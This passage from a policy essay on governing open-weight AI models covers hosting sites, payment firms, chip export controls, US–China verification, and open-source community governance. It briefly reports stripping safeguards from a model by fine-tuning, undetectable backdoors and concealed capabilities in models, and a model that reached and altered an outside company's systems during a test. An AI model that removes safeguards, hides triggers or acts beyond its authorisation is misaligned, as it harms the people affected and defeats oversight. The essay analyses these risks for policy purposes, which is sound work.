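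Barrett's types help explain the difference. Writing a security fix is a single best effort, since one competent team can do it for everybody. Installing it is an aggregate effort, and the Firefox experiment shows that publishing the fix can put people who haven't installed it at greater risk. Delay also achieves little if nobody has a reason to use the extra time. In the chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett observes that companies developed effective vaccines for diseases found everywhere but not for those that threaten only the poorest countries. Those countries had time but lacked the money to attract the research.

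The harder objection is that some harms allow no adequate defence. A disease can spread faster than anyone can develop a vaccine, whereas a software company can repair a flaw and a hospital can restore its files from a backup. SARS reached countries around the world within weeks in 2003, after China had kept the outbreak secret, and an engineered disease might spread faster still. MIRI similarly argues that people who lost control of a superintelligence might never get a second chance.

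Delay still helps against these dangers, because it postpones the harm and gives governments time to build general protections such as disease surveillance. But the agreement would have to prevent releases for as long as the danger lasted. If the ten companies in the earlier example faced the same decision once a year for ten years, the chance of at least one dangerous release would be 63% without the agreement and about 25% with it. That would be a great improvement for ordinary cybercrime, but a one-in-four chance is far too high for a model that could help someone start a pandemic. Most of that remaining risk comes from the two companies that never signed.

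## Binding the companies that release, host and run models

Someone who modifies an open model at home still relies on several businesses. One company published the weights, another stores the file on its website, and a third sells or rents out the chips that run the model. Premise 3 is that states cannot control diffuse developers well enough. The main reply is that states could regulate these businesses instead of the developers.

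The political scientists Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal set out a general theory of this approach in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (2017). Most accounts of regulation have two parties, a regulator that makes rules and a target that must follow them. Abbott and colleagues add an intermediary, which helps the regulator influence the target. Regulators rely on intermediaries for things they lack themselves, such as expertise or daily contact with the target. Banks act as intermediaries when they check customers for signs of money laundering.

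Intermediaries also have their own interests, and the target of a rule may have more influence over them than the regulator does. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the mortgage securities they were selling, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bad ones. A firm that could police open models may likewise get its revenue from the people it would have to police.

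| Firm | What it can see | What it can stop | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releaser | Its own test results, and what people do on its own service | Publication of the weights | They use an older model or another company's |
| Hosting site | The files, the accounts that upload them and the number of downloads | Downloads from its own site | They use another site or pass the file on directly |
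| Cloud provider | Who pays, and how many chips they use for how long | Use of its chips | They rent elsewhere, hide who they are or run a smaller model at home |
| Payment firm | Who pays whom | A site's income from card payments | They pay another way or share models for free |
| Chip seller | The first buyer | New sales | They buy from resellers or smugglers |

Only the releaser can act before anyone else has the weights. The other four can make a model harder to find or more expensive to run, which matters most when the model is large or has many users. Someone who has downloaded a small model and runs it on a home computer no longer needs any of them.

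### Hosting sites

*The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024) found that 1% of the models on Hugging Face received 99% of the downloads, while more than 70% had none. If that were still true of the 2.67 million public model repositories of February 2026, a reviewer could cover almost all downloads by examining about 27,000 of them. A large company could do that with automated tools. Such a review would reduce misuse overall, but an attacker needs only one copy of a model and can get it from an obscure account.

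Hugging Face and GitHub have both removed material that caused a scandal. In 2019 GitHub took down copies of DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of women into fake nudes. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from an abusive message board. In both cases people had already made copies and kept sharing them. The sites do much less about models that merely lack safeguards, and thousands of "uncensored" models remain on Hugging Face.

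A law could make model hosts do more. Under American copyright law, a website generally avoids liability for its users' uploads if it removes a file promptly after a valid complaint. A similar rule for dangerous models would give Hugging Face a strong reason to respond to complaints. Someone would still have to decide which models are dangerous, and a host that fears being sued may delete harmless ones.

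China blocks its residents from Hugging Face, yet Chinese companies' models make up 41% of the site's downloads, according to a June 2026 article in The Wire China by the AI governance researcher Kristy Loke and the computer scientist Stephen Casper. Longpre and colleagues put China's share at 17.1% for an earlier period, though the two figures may not count the same things. People in China can still get many of the same files from domestic sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope. A government can block its own residents from a foreign host, but removing a model from general circulation requires hosts in several countries to act.

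### Payment firms

The clearest case of pressure on a host came from payment companies. Civitai is a website where people share image-generating models, many of them for making sexual pictures. In April 2025, it banned several categories of sexual content under pressure from card companies. Its card processor cut it off anyway the following month. That same week, Civitai banned all models made to imitate real people, citing new American and European laws, so payment companies were not the only source of pressure.

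Civitai changed its rules for every user within weeks, whereas governments had struggled for years to limit fake sexual images. But in July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Payment firms have little influence over people who give models away for free, and Hugging Face depends much less than Civitai did on small card payments from hobbyists.

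It is also unclear whether payment firms should make such decisions. A card processor answers to its shareholders and has a reputation to protect, and it has no duty to hear an appeal from someone whose lawful model has been taken down. An agreement that relied on payment firms would need to specify what they must refuse, or they would decide for themselves.

### Cloud providers and chip sellers

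Running Kimi K3 at full size takes about twenty H100 chips, so most people who want to use it have to rent them or pay someone else to run the model. A company that releases a model can use its licence to set terms for the larger cloud providers. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. That clause brings Moonshot money, but a similar one could require hosts to watch for misuse. It would be easier to enforce than a term aimed at anonymous developers who modify the model, because the company would know whom to sue.

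The United States has recently given data centres a bigger part in enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence to supply overseas data centres that use American chips, rent out significant amounts of computing power and serve companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres and chip exporters must check who their customers are and who owns them. The rule also requires a licence, with an exception for American companies, to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

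This is regulation through intermediaries almost exactly as Abbott and colleagues describe it, but it targets Chinese companies that train advanced models. It doesn't cover a Canadian who rents eight chips for a day to remove a model's safeguards. Governments could extend the same customer checks to smaller jobs, but the provider would still see only a customer using eight chips for a day, as thousands of legitimate customers do. Customer checks therefore work much better for limits on large training runs than for rules about fine-tuning.

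Smugglers also get around chip controls. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips in about eight months (Gomes, *The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026). At around $31,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, enough for more than 300 clusters of the largest size the Scher draft would leave unregistered. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes that better algorithms have reduced the number of chips a developer needs, and concludes that people will get round any single point of control. It recommends several layers of control, including compute thresholds and limits on access to running models.

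Five thousand chips is still a small fraction of the world's stock, which Epoch AI estimated at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s. Smuggling on this scale could supply many small groups that modify models, or one fairly large training run, but not a rival to the biggest companies.

### Where export controls have force

Export controls immediately affect a company that still runs its own model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Khawam explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers. The government later reversed the decision. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order would have stopped its own service but left every downloaded copy running.

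Khawam's view that export controls work only at the right chokepoints therefore suggests controlling the weights before release, while one company holds them, and the chips that people need afterwards. American rules have mostly left release itself alone. A rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But it did not apply to published weights, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), so a company could have avoided the requirement by publishing its model's weights.

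The government never enforced that rule, and the Trump administration viewed open models more favorably. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, publicly opposed export controls on open models (Export Compliance Daily, *White House Official*, 2025).

### The American dispute of 2026

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 reopened the argument. The administration was reportedly considering adding Moonshot to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply with certain goods and technology. Sharma reports that it was also considering an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were possible. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) observed that the American and Chinese governments had both signalled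 plans to rein in open models.

The Entity List mainly restricts what Americans send to a company, so it could cut Moonshot off from chips and software without stopping anyone from downloading K3. The hosting order would instead apply to Hugging Face and the cloud providers, and it would affect far more users.

The administration's reasons were partly commercial. Some officials accused Chinese companies of copying closed American models by training their own on those models' answers, a practice called distillation. The accusation and the remedy had little to do with whether K3 was dangerous.

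On 24 July, 32 companies and industry groups published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter opposing broad restrictions. More than 200 others later signed it. They argued that open models increase competition and let organisations keep control of their own data. They accepted that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they opposed a ban because defenders need models as capable as the attackers', according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). They also warned that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

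The signatories included Hugging Face, GitHub, Microsoft and Nvidia. Any government that wanted to restrict open models through intermediaries would need these firms' cooperation, and they make money when people share, host and run models. That doesn't make their arguments wrong, but a regulator could not assume they would enforce a rule they had opposed. It would need inspections or penalties for the intermediaries too.

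Some people on the other side of the dispute also rejected a ban. According to SiliconANGLE, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote that the company had never called for one and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. Anthropic's own statement said the danger was authoritarian governments using powerful AI against their rivals or their own people, and that it did not matter whether the weights were open.

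Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls for the government to abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims, but also holds that the firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, similarly proposes in his blog post *Responsibility follows control* that each rule should apply to whoever controls the relevant decision, and that governments should block a release only when other safeguards could not prevent a serious danger in time. Both critics of bans would therefore accept much of the case for regulating intermediaries.

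### Whether to test open models

The government had meanwhile set up a voluntary programme to review the risks of advanced models before release, but apparently left out open ones. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls leaving them out a mistake. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, reached and altered an outside company's systems during a test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor. MacCarthy argues that publishing the weights is no reason to test the successor less strictly.

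The usual objection is that testing an open model is pointless because criminals will use a copy without the safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning or distillation. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers stripped the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than $0.20.

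This reply is only partly convincing, because a company that runs a closed model can inspect the examples, close the account and fix the weakness. A better answer is to test the model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

MacCarthy would ban models that fail a review, because a review is useful only if failing it has consequences. American law could reach the sites where people find the weights and the cloud companies that run them. The models might survive on hidden parts of the internet, but ordinary companies and users would stay away, much as sanctions drove most activity away from Tornado Cash.

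### What a ban would involve

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answers depend largely on which act the law forbids.

A ban on publishing model weights is the only kind that would prevent their release, but it would bind only companies in the country that passed it. An American ban would not stop Moonshot from publishing in China. An American ban on hosting would cover foreign models too, but only on American sites. If the law forbids companies to run a model as a service, most businesses will stop using it quickly, but people with their own machines can keep running it.

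A ban on downloading would be the hardest to enforce and to defend in court, and Sharma doubts that it would be lawful. The 1977 sanctions law that the Treasury used against Tornado Cash may be one obstacle, because it bars the president from restricting imports of "informational materials". American judges relied partly on that exception in 2020 when they blocked an attempt to ban the video app TikTok, but courts have not yet decided whether model weights qualify. Constitutional protection of speech may be another obstacle. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but advises building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

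Congress has so far avoided these problems because every restriction it has enacted, Sharma notes, covers only what the government itself uses. For example, it ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Such rules are easy to enforce but have almost no effect on private modifiers.

### China's draft controls

China may restrict its own open models before the United States does. According to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), Reuters reported on 8 July 2026 that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The most restrictive option was to forbid public release. On 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced K3, President Xi Jinping gave a speech in Shanghai urging his audience to encourage open source and calling for laws and emergency systems to keep AI secure.

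Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe an emerging three-level system. Companies could release basic models freely, frontier models would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. Open release has served Beijing well, partly by giving Chinese chipmakers a common set of models to design for, so the government has reasons to keep most of it.

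In October the ministry published draft export controls for 23 AI technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists some that would be banned from export, including the core technology of large models trained on important and sensitive national data. Others would need a licence. The controls would apply when a company deploys a model abroad that contains restricted technology, but not when foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Open-source exports would get a simpler licence, and anything already public would be exempt.

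If the final rules keep this design, Chinese companies could still sell access to their best models while the state decides which weights leave the country. That would favour hosted access, which lets companies monitor users and cut them off. Kimi K3 and everything else already on Hugging Face would stay available. In introducing its October paper, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, the think tank CNAS described the draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long-standing support for open models.

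The ministry presented the controls partly as protection against AI that writes malicious software on its own. Officials would have to recognise such models before release, and CNAS points out that there are no reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities. If they wrongly approve a model, it spreads around the world like any other.

### Who pays for restriction

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open models may move the danger elsewhere while harming poorer countries. Few countries can train an advanced model. Only 39 host a public cloud region (a group of data centres that a cloud company rents out), and only 30 have regions with AI chips. China and the United States together have 49 such regions, and the rest of the world has 52. A country without one can still download a small open model, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it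 to its own language and laws. If rich countries stop the supply of open models, that country must send its data to a foreign company or go without.

Gomes argues that the same restriction would push users towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and private copies, where regulators see less. Combining it with an alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud service, would keep more people where regulators can see them, though those who want to avoid oversight would still leave. Gomes prefers a third course, in which weights circulate freely and chips record or limit what people do with them. That would require new hardware in wide use, and older chips without these features would remain in use for years.

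The evidence for displacement is uneven. Gomes relies mainly on chip smuggling and on a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden AI tools. Neither shows what happens when governments restrict weights. A closer parallel is Civitai, whose users moved their banned models to another site within weeks. The response to the June order against Anthropic also suggests displacement. According to a Lawfare article, a Japanese laboratory advertised its new model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the American contractor Palantir advised customers to seek independence through open models.

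A restriction does less good if criminals switch to other models, though it may still do some. However many switch, it harms innocent hospitals and ministries in poorer countries, and an agreement that ignored this harm would give those countries' governments a good reason to stay out.

Sharma shows why open models do not make such countries fully independent either. A government keeps the weights it has downloaded, but it depends on the supplier for the next version, and often for chips and cloud services. In 2025 Malaysia launched what it called sovereign AI, a DeepSeek model running on Huawei chips, and withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Sharma and Hedlin both want the United States to offer good open models of its own. That would help an agreement by drawing users towards releasers that had accepted its limits.

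### Rules that rivals could check

MacCarthy sees offshore hosts and developers as the real weakness of an American ban, and cooperation with China as the remedy. Loke and Casper think open models are an unusually good place to begin such cooperation. Verification often obstructs arms-control negotiations because each side may have to show the other something secret. But once a company has published its weights, researchers anywhere can download them and test whether the model meets an agreed standard, without visiting a laboratory or trusting a rival's report.

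Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody should publish a model that, after hostile fine-tuning, could meaningfully help a novice with a biological weapon. American scientists could run the agreed attack on each new Chinese model and publish the results, and Chinese scientists could do the same with American models. If they disagreed, a third country could repeat the test on an identical copy of the model.

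Loke and Casper also see common interests. Both governments promote open models, and a disaster caused by an open model would turn the public in both countries against the technology. Officials in both countries already test open models. China's internet regulator has urged developers to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and a think tank close to the government has examined 15 Chinese coding models for misuse and other risks. An American government centre has tested DeepSeek's models. Loke and Casper would start with a technical working group that met regularly and might later agree on standards for high-risk releases.

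Inspection happens after publication, so it can expose a violation and perhaps deter the next one, but the dangerous weights are already public. To prevent the release, inspectors would need access beforehand, and each country would again have to trust someone with an unpublished model. The inspectors could at least take a cryptographic fingerprint of the file they tested, so that anyone could later confirm that the company published the same file.

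Tests can also show that a model has a dangerous ability more easily than they can show that it lacks one. Testers may fail to find the fine-tuning data or tools that would bring out the ability, and a developer might hide something on purpose. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer of certain simple kinds of model can plant a secret trigger that nobody could feasibly find, even with all the weights. The proof doesn't cover large language models, but it rules out any general guarantee that inspecting a model's weights will reveal everything.

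Published weights also reveal nothing about the models a company keeps private. Anthropic suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that a Chinese laboratory trains in secret and gives only to the army. An agreement on open release would not cover that model, so a government concerned mostly with military rivalry would gain little from it. The agreement would address misuse by criminals and other private groups, which is the problem decentralized developers pose.

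Loke and Casper acknowledge that the American and Chinese governments mistrust each other. China values open models partly because they weaken the effect of American chip controls, and American officials worry about losing their technological lead. Either government could design a safety standard to exclude the other country's products. MacCarthy suggests making access to the American market depend on passing a safety review, which would give Chinese companies a reason to comply. Such a review would be easy to abuse unless the same tests applied to American models.

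The talks have not yet produced a rule about publishing weights. After a summit in Beijing earlier in 2026, American media reported that the agenda had included the misuse of open-source tools by private groups, though neither government confirmed it. AsiaOne reports that in September the two countries set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI, and that they have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons.

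If they did agree on one, China might find it easier to carry out than the United States would. China's draft controls would let officials refuse a licence, whereas Cheung and Wang write that the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights. An American president could promise that no American company would release a model above some threshold, but the government probably couldn't keep that promise unless Congress passed a law.

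## How software communities make and enforce rules

Premise 1 of the argument is that an agreement restrains only people who consent to it or are controlled by one of its parties. Open-source software suggests that a community's own rules can also restrain people. Its largest projects rely on volunteers and employees of rival companies in many countries, and most of them follow the projects' rules, although no government wrote those rules and courts rarely enforce them. If developer communities adopted an agreement's limits as their own, the limits might reach people who never accepted the agreement and whom no state monitors.

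### Votes, maintainers and rough consensus

Debian, a free operating system, makes its biggest decisions by voting. It describes itself as an association of individuals, about a thousand of whom became developers after existing members checked who they were. Debian's constitution lets the developers recall their elected leader, overrule the technical committee by a two-to-one majority, and amend the constitution by three to one. Because Debian knows its members and their votes are final, it could consent to an agreement. But the constitution obliges nobody to do any work, so a vote can settle what Debian distributes without binding its developers in what they do elsewhere.

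Maintainers decide, without a vote, which changes enter the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most servers and all Android phones. Someone who wants to change the kernel emails a patch, a proposed edit to the code, to the maintainer of the relevant part. If the maintainer accepts the patch, it goes up through more senior maintainers to Linus Torvalds, who began Linux in 1991 and decides what enters the main version. In practice, the rules are the requirements a patch must meet to be accepted.

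The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the technical standards that let computers communicate online, and anyone can take part by joining a mailing list. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains that the IETF can hardly vote, because it has no members and nobody could work out who had a vote. Instead, the chair of a working group looks for "rough consensus" by asking whether anyone cannot live with a proposal, and why. The group then has to change the proposal or give a reasoned answer to the objection. If the chair judges the answer good enough, the proposal goes forward even if the objector is still unhappy, though the objector can appeal.

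Under this procedure, five people with an unanswered objection can stop a proposal that a hundred others support. A proposal with only five supporters can also pass over a hundred opponents if the group has answered their objections, so packing a meeting achieves little. A group open to anyone can still reach final decisions this way, as long as it accepts the chair's judgement.

IETF standards are voluntary, but a company that ignores one may make equipment that can't exchange data with anyone else's. This puts pressure to comply even on companies that never sent anyone to a meeting.

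### The University of Minnesota ban

These bodies can refuse someone's work, criticise it in public and, in the end, exclude the person, but they cannot fine anyone. These penalties matter to programmers because other people help to maintain a patch once it is in the kernel, and because employers look at a programmer's record when hiring.

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota emailed patches to kernel developers under false names. They had deliberately put flaws in some of the patches to see whether reviewers would notice, and they wrote a paper about these "hypocrite commits". In April 2021, the developers received more faulty patches from the university. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable version of the kernel, thought they were another experiment and banned all contributions from the university.

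The university's computer science department responded to the ban within a day, announcing in its *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021) that it had suspended the research. The researchers apologised three days later, according to a list of documents from the University of Minnesota, and they withdrew the paper. In May the department apologised again in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021).

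Kroah-Hartman could act this fast because no hearing was required, and the result was not entirely fair. In his email *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021), Kees Cook responded to another developer, Pavel Machek, who had objected that nobody at the university had deceived anyone in 2021. Cook agreed that an announcement by Kroah-Hartman could have distinguished more clearly between deliberate flaws and honest mistakes. The ban also covered everyone else at the university, including people who had nothing to do with the experiment.

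More than 80 developers helped re-examine over 150 of the university's patches, and Kroah-Hartman reverted 37, Mayank Sharma reports in *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*. The kernel's Technical Advisory Board found that none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*.

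The board also recommended written guidance for researchers (LWN, *The TAB report on the UMN affair*, 2021), and Cook (2022) posted a first draft ten months after the ban. The Linux kernel community's *Researcher Guidelines* explain that developers have consented to receive patches sent in good faith, but not deliberately flawed ones.

The ban worked largely because the target was a university, which had a reputation to protect, could order its staff to stop, and could not return the next day under another name. A ban on the university's email addresses would not have blocked the false names used in 2020, and the developers learned of the experiment only because the researchers publicised it.

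### The xz backdoor

The Minnesota case led Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, to warn in *An update on the UMN affair* (2021) that overworked maintainers don't have time to review every patch properly and so have to trust the people who send them. An attacker using the name Jia Tan was about to exploit that trust in xz, a file-compression program that many Linux systems include.

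The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed the campaign in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Lasse Collin maintained xz alone. Jia Tan sent a first, harmless patch in October 2021 and kept helping. In 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained about slow progress and urged Collin to hand over the project. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby. Cox thinks the Kumar and Ens accounts were probably fakes, created to make Collin give Jia Tan more control. By the end of the year Jia Tan was a maintainer and, as The Intercept (2024) explains, could add code without anyone's approval.

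In February 2024, Jia Tan hid a backdoor in xz, inside files that looked like test data. On some widely used versions of Linux, it would have let the attacker run commands without logging in. Debian added the infected release to its development version two days later. Nearly five weeks after the release, Andres Freund, a software engineer, looked into why logins on a test machine had become about half a second slower. He traced the delay to xz and reported the backdoor.

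Corbet (2024), in *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, thinks the discovery of the XZ backdoor was extremely lucky, but also depended on skilled people being able to inspect the software and find out why it was behaving oddly. Someone who notices odd behaviour in an AI model can't trace the cause through its weights in the same way.

Reputation usually restrains people because it takes years to earn and they want to keep it. Jia Tan spent more than two years earning one in order to use it up in a single attack. When the developers found out, they could remove the code and shut out the account, but they had no person to punish. Corbet suspects that a state was behind the attack. Such an attacker can wait as long as necessary and loses very little by giving up a false name.

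The developers also could not recall every copy. In August 2025, the security firm Binarly still found the backdoor in a dozen ready-made Debian packages on the sharing site Docker Hub. Debian chose to leave them there as historical artefacts, according to Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack*.

### The right to fork

Anyone excluded from an open-source project can copy its code and keep developing it. In 2014, after Debian adopted a new startup program, some opponents left and built their own version, called Devuan. Such copies, known as forks, also restrain a project's leaders. When Oracle took over the OpenOffice word processor and spreadsheet in 2010, many of its developers left to start LibreOffice, which soon replaced it on most Linux systems.

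The more a person needs the others' future work, the more exclusion hurts. The kernel changes constantly, so anyone who maintains a separate version has to keep merging thousands of other people's changes or fall behind on security. A released model is a finished file, so people who modify it don't need the company again until the next model comes out. They also don't send their changes back for approval, so Moonshot has no queue of fine-tuned versions of Kimi K3 to review. Refusing a contribution, the most common sanction in software, therefore has no real equivalent among people who modify models.

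Open-source communities also have a rule against the kind of limit an AI agreement might include. The Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative has maintained since 1998, is the usual test of whether a licence counts as open source. It requires licences to allow modified versions, which protects the right to fork. It also forbids them to restrict the use of a program in any "field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research. The definition began as Debian's guidelines for the software it would include.

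One practical reason for this was that the drafters wanted companies to use open software and contribute to it. Another was that an operating system combines thousands of programs, and if each had its own list of forbidden uses, nobody could keep track of them all. Restrictions can also outlive their purpose. Bruce Perens, who drafted the guidelines, gave the example of a circuit-design program from Berkeley whose licence barred the South African police from using it. After apartheid ended, people who built on the program still had to pass on the ban.

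AI licences that forbid harmful uses therefore do not meet the definition. A community that added an agreement's ban on certain uses to its licences would give up a principle its members have defended for almost thirty years. But the definition applies only to licences, so a maintainer can still refuse to add a feature, and a website's operators can refuse to host a file.

### What people who run models at home want

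The most detailed evidence of modifiers' own views comes from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run and adapt open models on their own machines. For *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. They used a program to sort the posts into 56 topics, chose 23 relevant ones, and selected 134 posts from among the most discussed. One researcher then coded the discussions by theme, and the whole team debated the interpretation.

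Members disagreed about what "open" means. Some insisted that a model is open source only if its makers also publish the training data and code, so that others can rebuild it. Others, whom Lee and colleagues call pragmatists, replied that hardly anyone could afford to retrain a large model, so the weights were worth far more to them than the code. Members mostly valued openness because it let them keep private data at home, avoid updates that broke their work, and experiment without paying for each request. One calculated that processing eight billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest online service.

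Regulation was unpopular with members, who described it as a way for large companies to keep out competitors. They thought a Californian bill would require a "kill switch", and objected that this could not work for a model that anyone can copy. They considered the risk of misuse low and thought the problem of bad actors could not be solved, since such people would exist with or without open models. Some predicted that if trusted sites stopped carrying models, people would get them from less secure sources. Others thought that companies released weights partly to make later laws unenforceable, which is close to premise 3.

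Members also objected to safety filters, and one compared a filtered model to "a dull knife that can't cut". They used "uncensored" models for horror stories and erotic role-play, among other things. Many chose open models partly because they could remove the safeguards.

The study can't show how common these opinions are. It focused on the busiest discussions, and at least half the people in the sample commented only once. It also ends in January 2025, well before open models could turn published security fixes into working attacks, so some members may have changed their minds about misuse.

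The forum does enforce some standards. When people posted impressive test results, experienced members checked whether they had picked only the favourable ones, and authors who were criticised for this usually ran new tests or improved the model. Members also discussed the danger of malicious model files. Both problems could harm members themselves, and the kernel's rules similarly protect the kernel and its users. An agreement on misuse would mostly protect outsiders, such as the patients of a hospital under attack, and neither community has a comparable rule to protect them.

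### Ostrom's principles

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people share fisheries, forests and irrigation water without ruining them. One of the examples in *Governing the Commons* (1990) is the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the common pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined anyone who broke it and kept half of the money. From cases like this, Ostrom drew eight principles that long-lasting arrangements tend to share. Communities of model modifiers compare with them as follows:

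1. The resource and its users have clear boundaries. This fails, because anyone can download a model and open an account.
2. The rules suit local conditions. Modifiers' technical conventions do. For example, members of r/LocalLLaMA backed a common file format after repeated changes had broken their tools. They have no such convention on misuse.
3. People who must follow the rules can help to change them. This holds, since anyone can join the discussion or start a fork.
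4. The users monitor one another, or appoint someone who answers to them. They do this for models and test results that people publish. It fails for what people do on their own computers.
5. Penalties start small and grow. Communities have the small ones, such as criticism and deleted posts. The principle fails for serious offences, because a person expelled from a forum still has the model.
6. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. Comment threads and moderators are usually enough for technical quarrels.
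7. Governments respect the users' right to organise. This mostly holds for now, though a law against sharing weights would weaken it.
8. In large systems, small groups form part of larger ones. This fails, because forums, code projects and hosting sites overlap without any larger body that could hold them all to a common rule.

The four failures are in boundaries, monitoring, serious penalties and larger structures, which are the areas an agreement on misuse would rely on most. Törbel's villagers also had a stronger reason to watch one another than people who modify models do. If one family sent too many cows, the other families' cows had less to eat. Copying a model uses nothing up, and other modifiers rarely suffer when somebody misuses one.

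Developers who modify open models all depend on companies and governments being willing to let new weights be public. Misuse can use up that willingness, and a disaster caused by an open model could lead companies to withhold the next one. This gives the community a reason to police itself, but it doesn't deter someone who is planning an attack and doesn't care about the next release.

### Amateur biologists

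Amateur biologists have also worried that one person's behaviour could lead to everybody losing their freedom. In 2004 the FBI investigated Steve Kurtz as a suspected bioterrorist. Kurtz was an artist in Buffalo who kept harmless bacteria at home for an exhibition. In 2011, amateurs from Europe and North America met in London and San Francisco and drafted two codes of ethics, which both call for openness, safety and purely peaceful uses. The FBI had meanwhile started getting to know local groups. In 2012 it hosted a conference for them in California and encouraged them to report anything suspicious.

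There is little evidence that the codes changed anyone's conduct, and no study seems to have compared what amateurs did before and after 2011. *Seven Myths and Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013) reports a survey in which only 8% of amateurs worked exclusively at home. That is reassuring, but shared laboratories have their own safety rules, so the codes may have contributed nothing to safety. The lack of any known attack by an amateur is also weak evidence that the codes worked, since few amateurs would have had the skill or the motive.

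The codes also did not stop people from taking risks in public, and had no penalties for doing so. In 2017 Josiah Zayner, who sold gene-editing kits to amateurs, injected himself with a home-made gene therapy at a conference. A few months later Aaron Traywick, who ran a small biotechnology company, injected himself with an untested herpes treatment in front of an audience. American regulators warned that selling gene therapies for people to use on themselves was illegal, and California passed a law in 2019 requiring warning labels on gene-editing kits.

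The contact with the FBI may have been more useful than the codes, because amateurs knew whom to call and agents learned what ordinary amateur work looked like. It is hard to be sure, since there seems to be no public count of the resulting reports. Shared laboratories can also lock someone out, which forces that person to find another freezer and centrifuge, and r/LocalLLaMA lacks that sanction.

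### Treaties and communities compared

Software communities restrain some people whom no agreement binds and no state controls, so premise 1 is false if it means that nothing else can restrain an outsider. But communities can restrain only people who want something from them, such as a place for their code, and this helps an agreement only if the community supports the agreement's aim.

| | Treaty enforced by states | Community governance |
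|---|---|---|
| Who consents? | Governments, which then bind their residents | People who choose to take part |
| Who monitors? | Inspectors, regulators and police | Maintainers and other members, who see only public work |
| What is punished? | Breaking the law, with fines or prison | Bad faith and bad work, with refusal, criticism or exclusion |
| How does one leave? | A state gives notice (90 days for the Chemical Weapons Convention), but a resident has to emigrate | By walking away, or by starting a fork |
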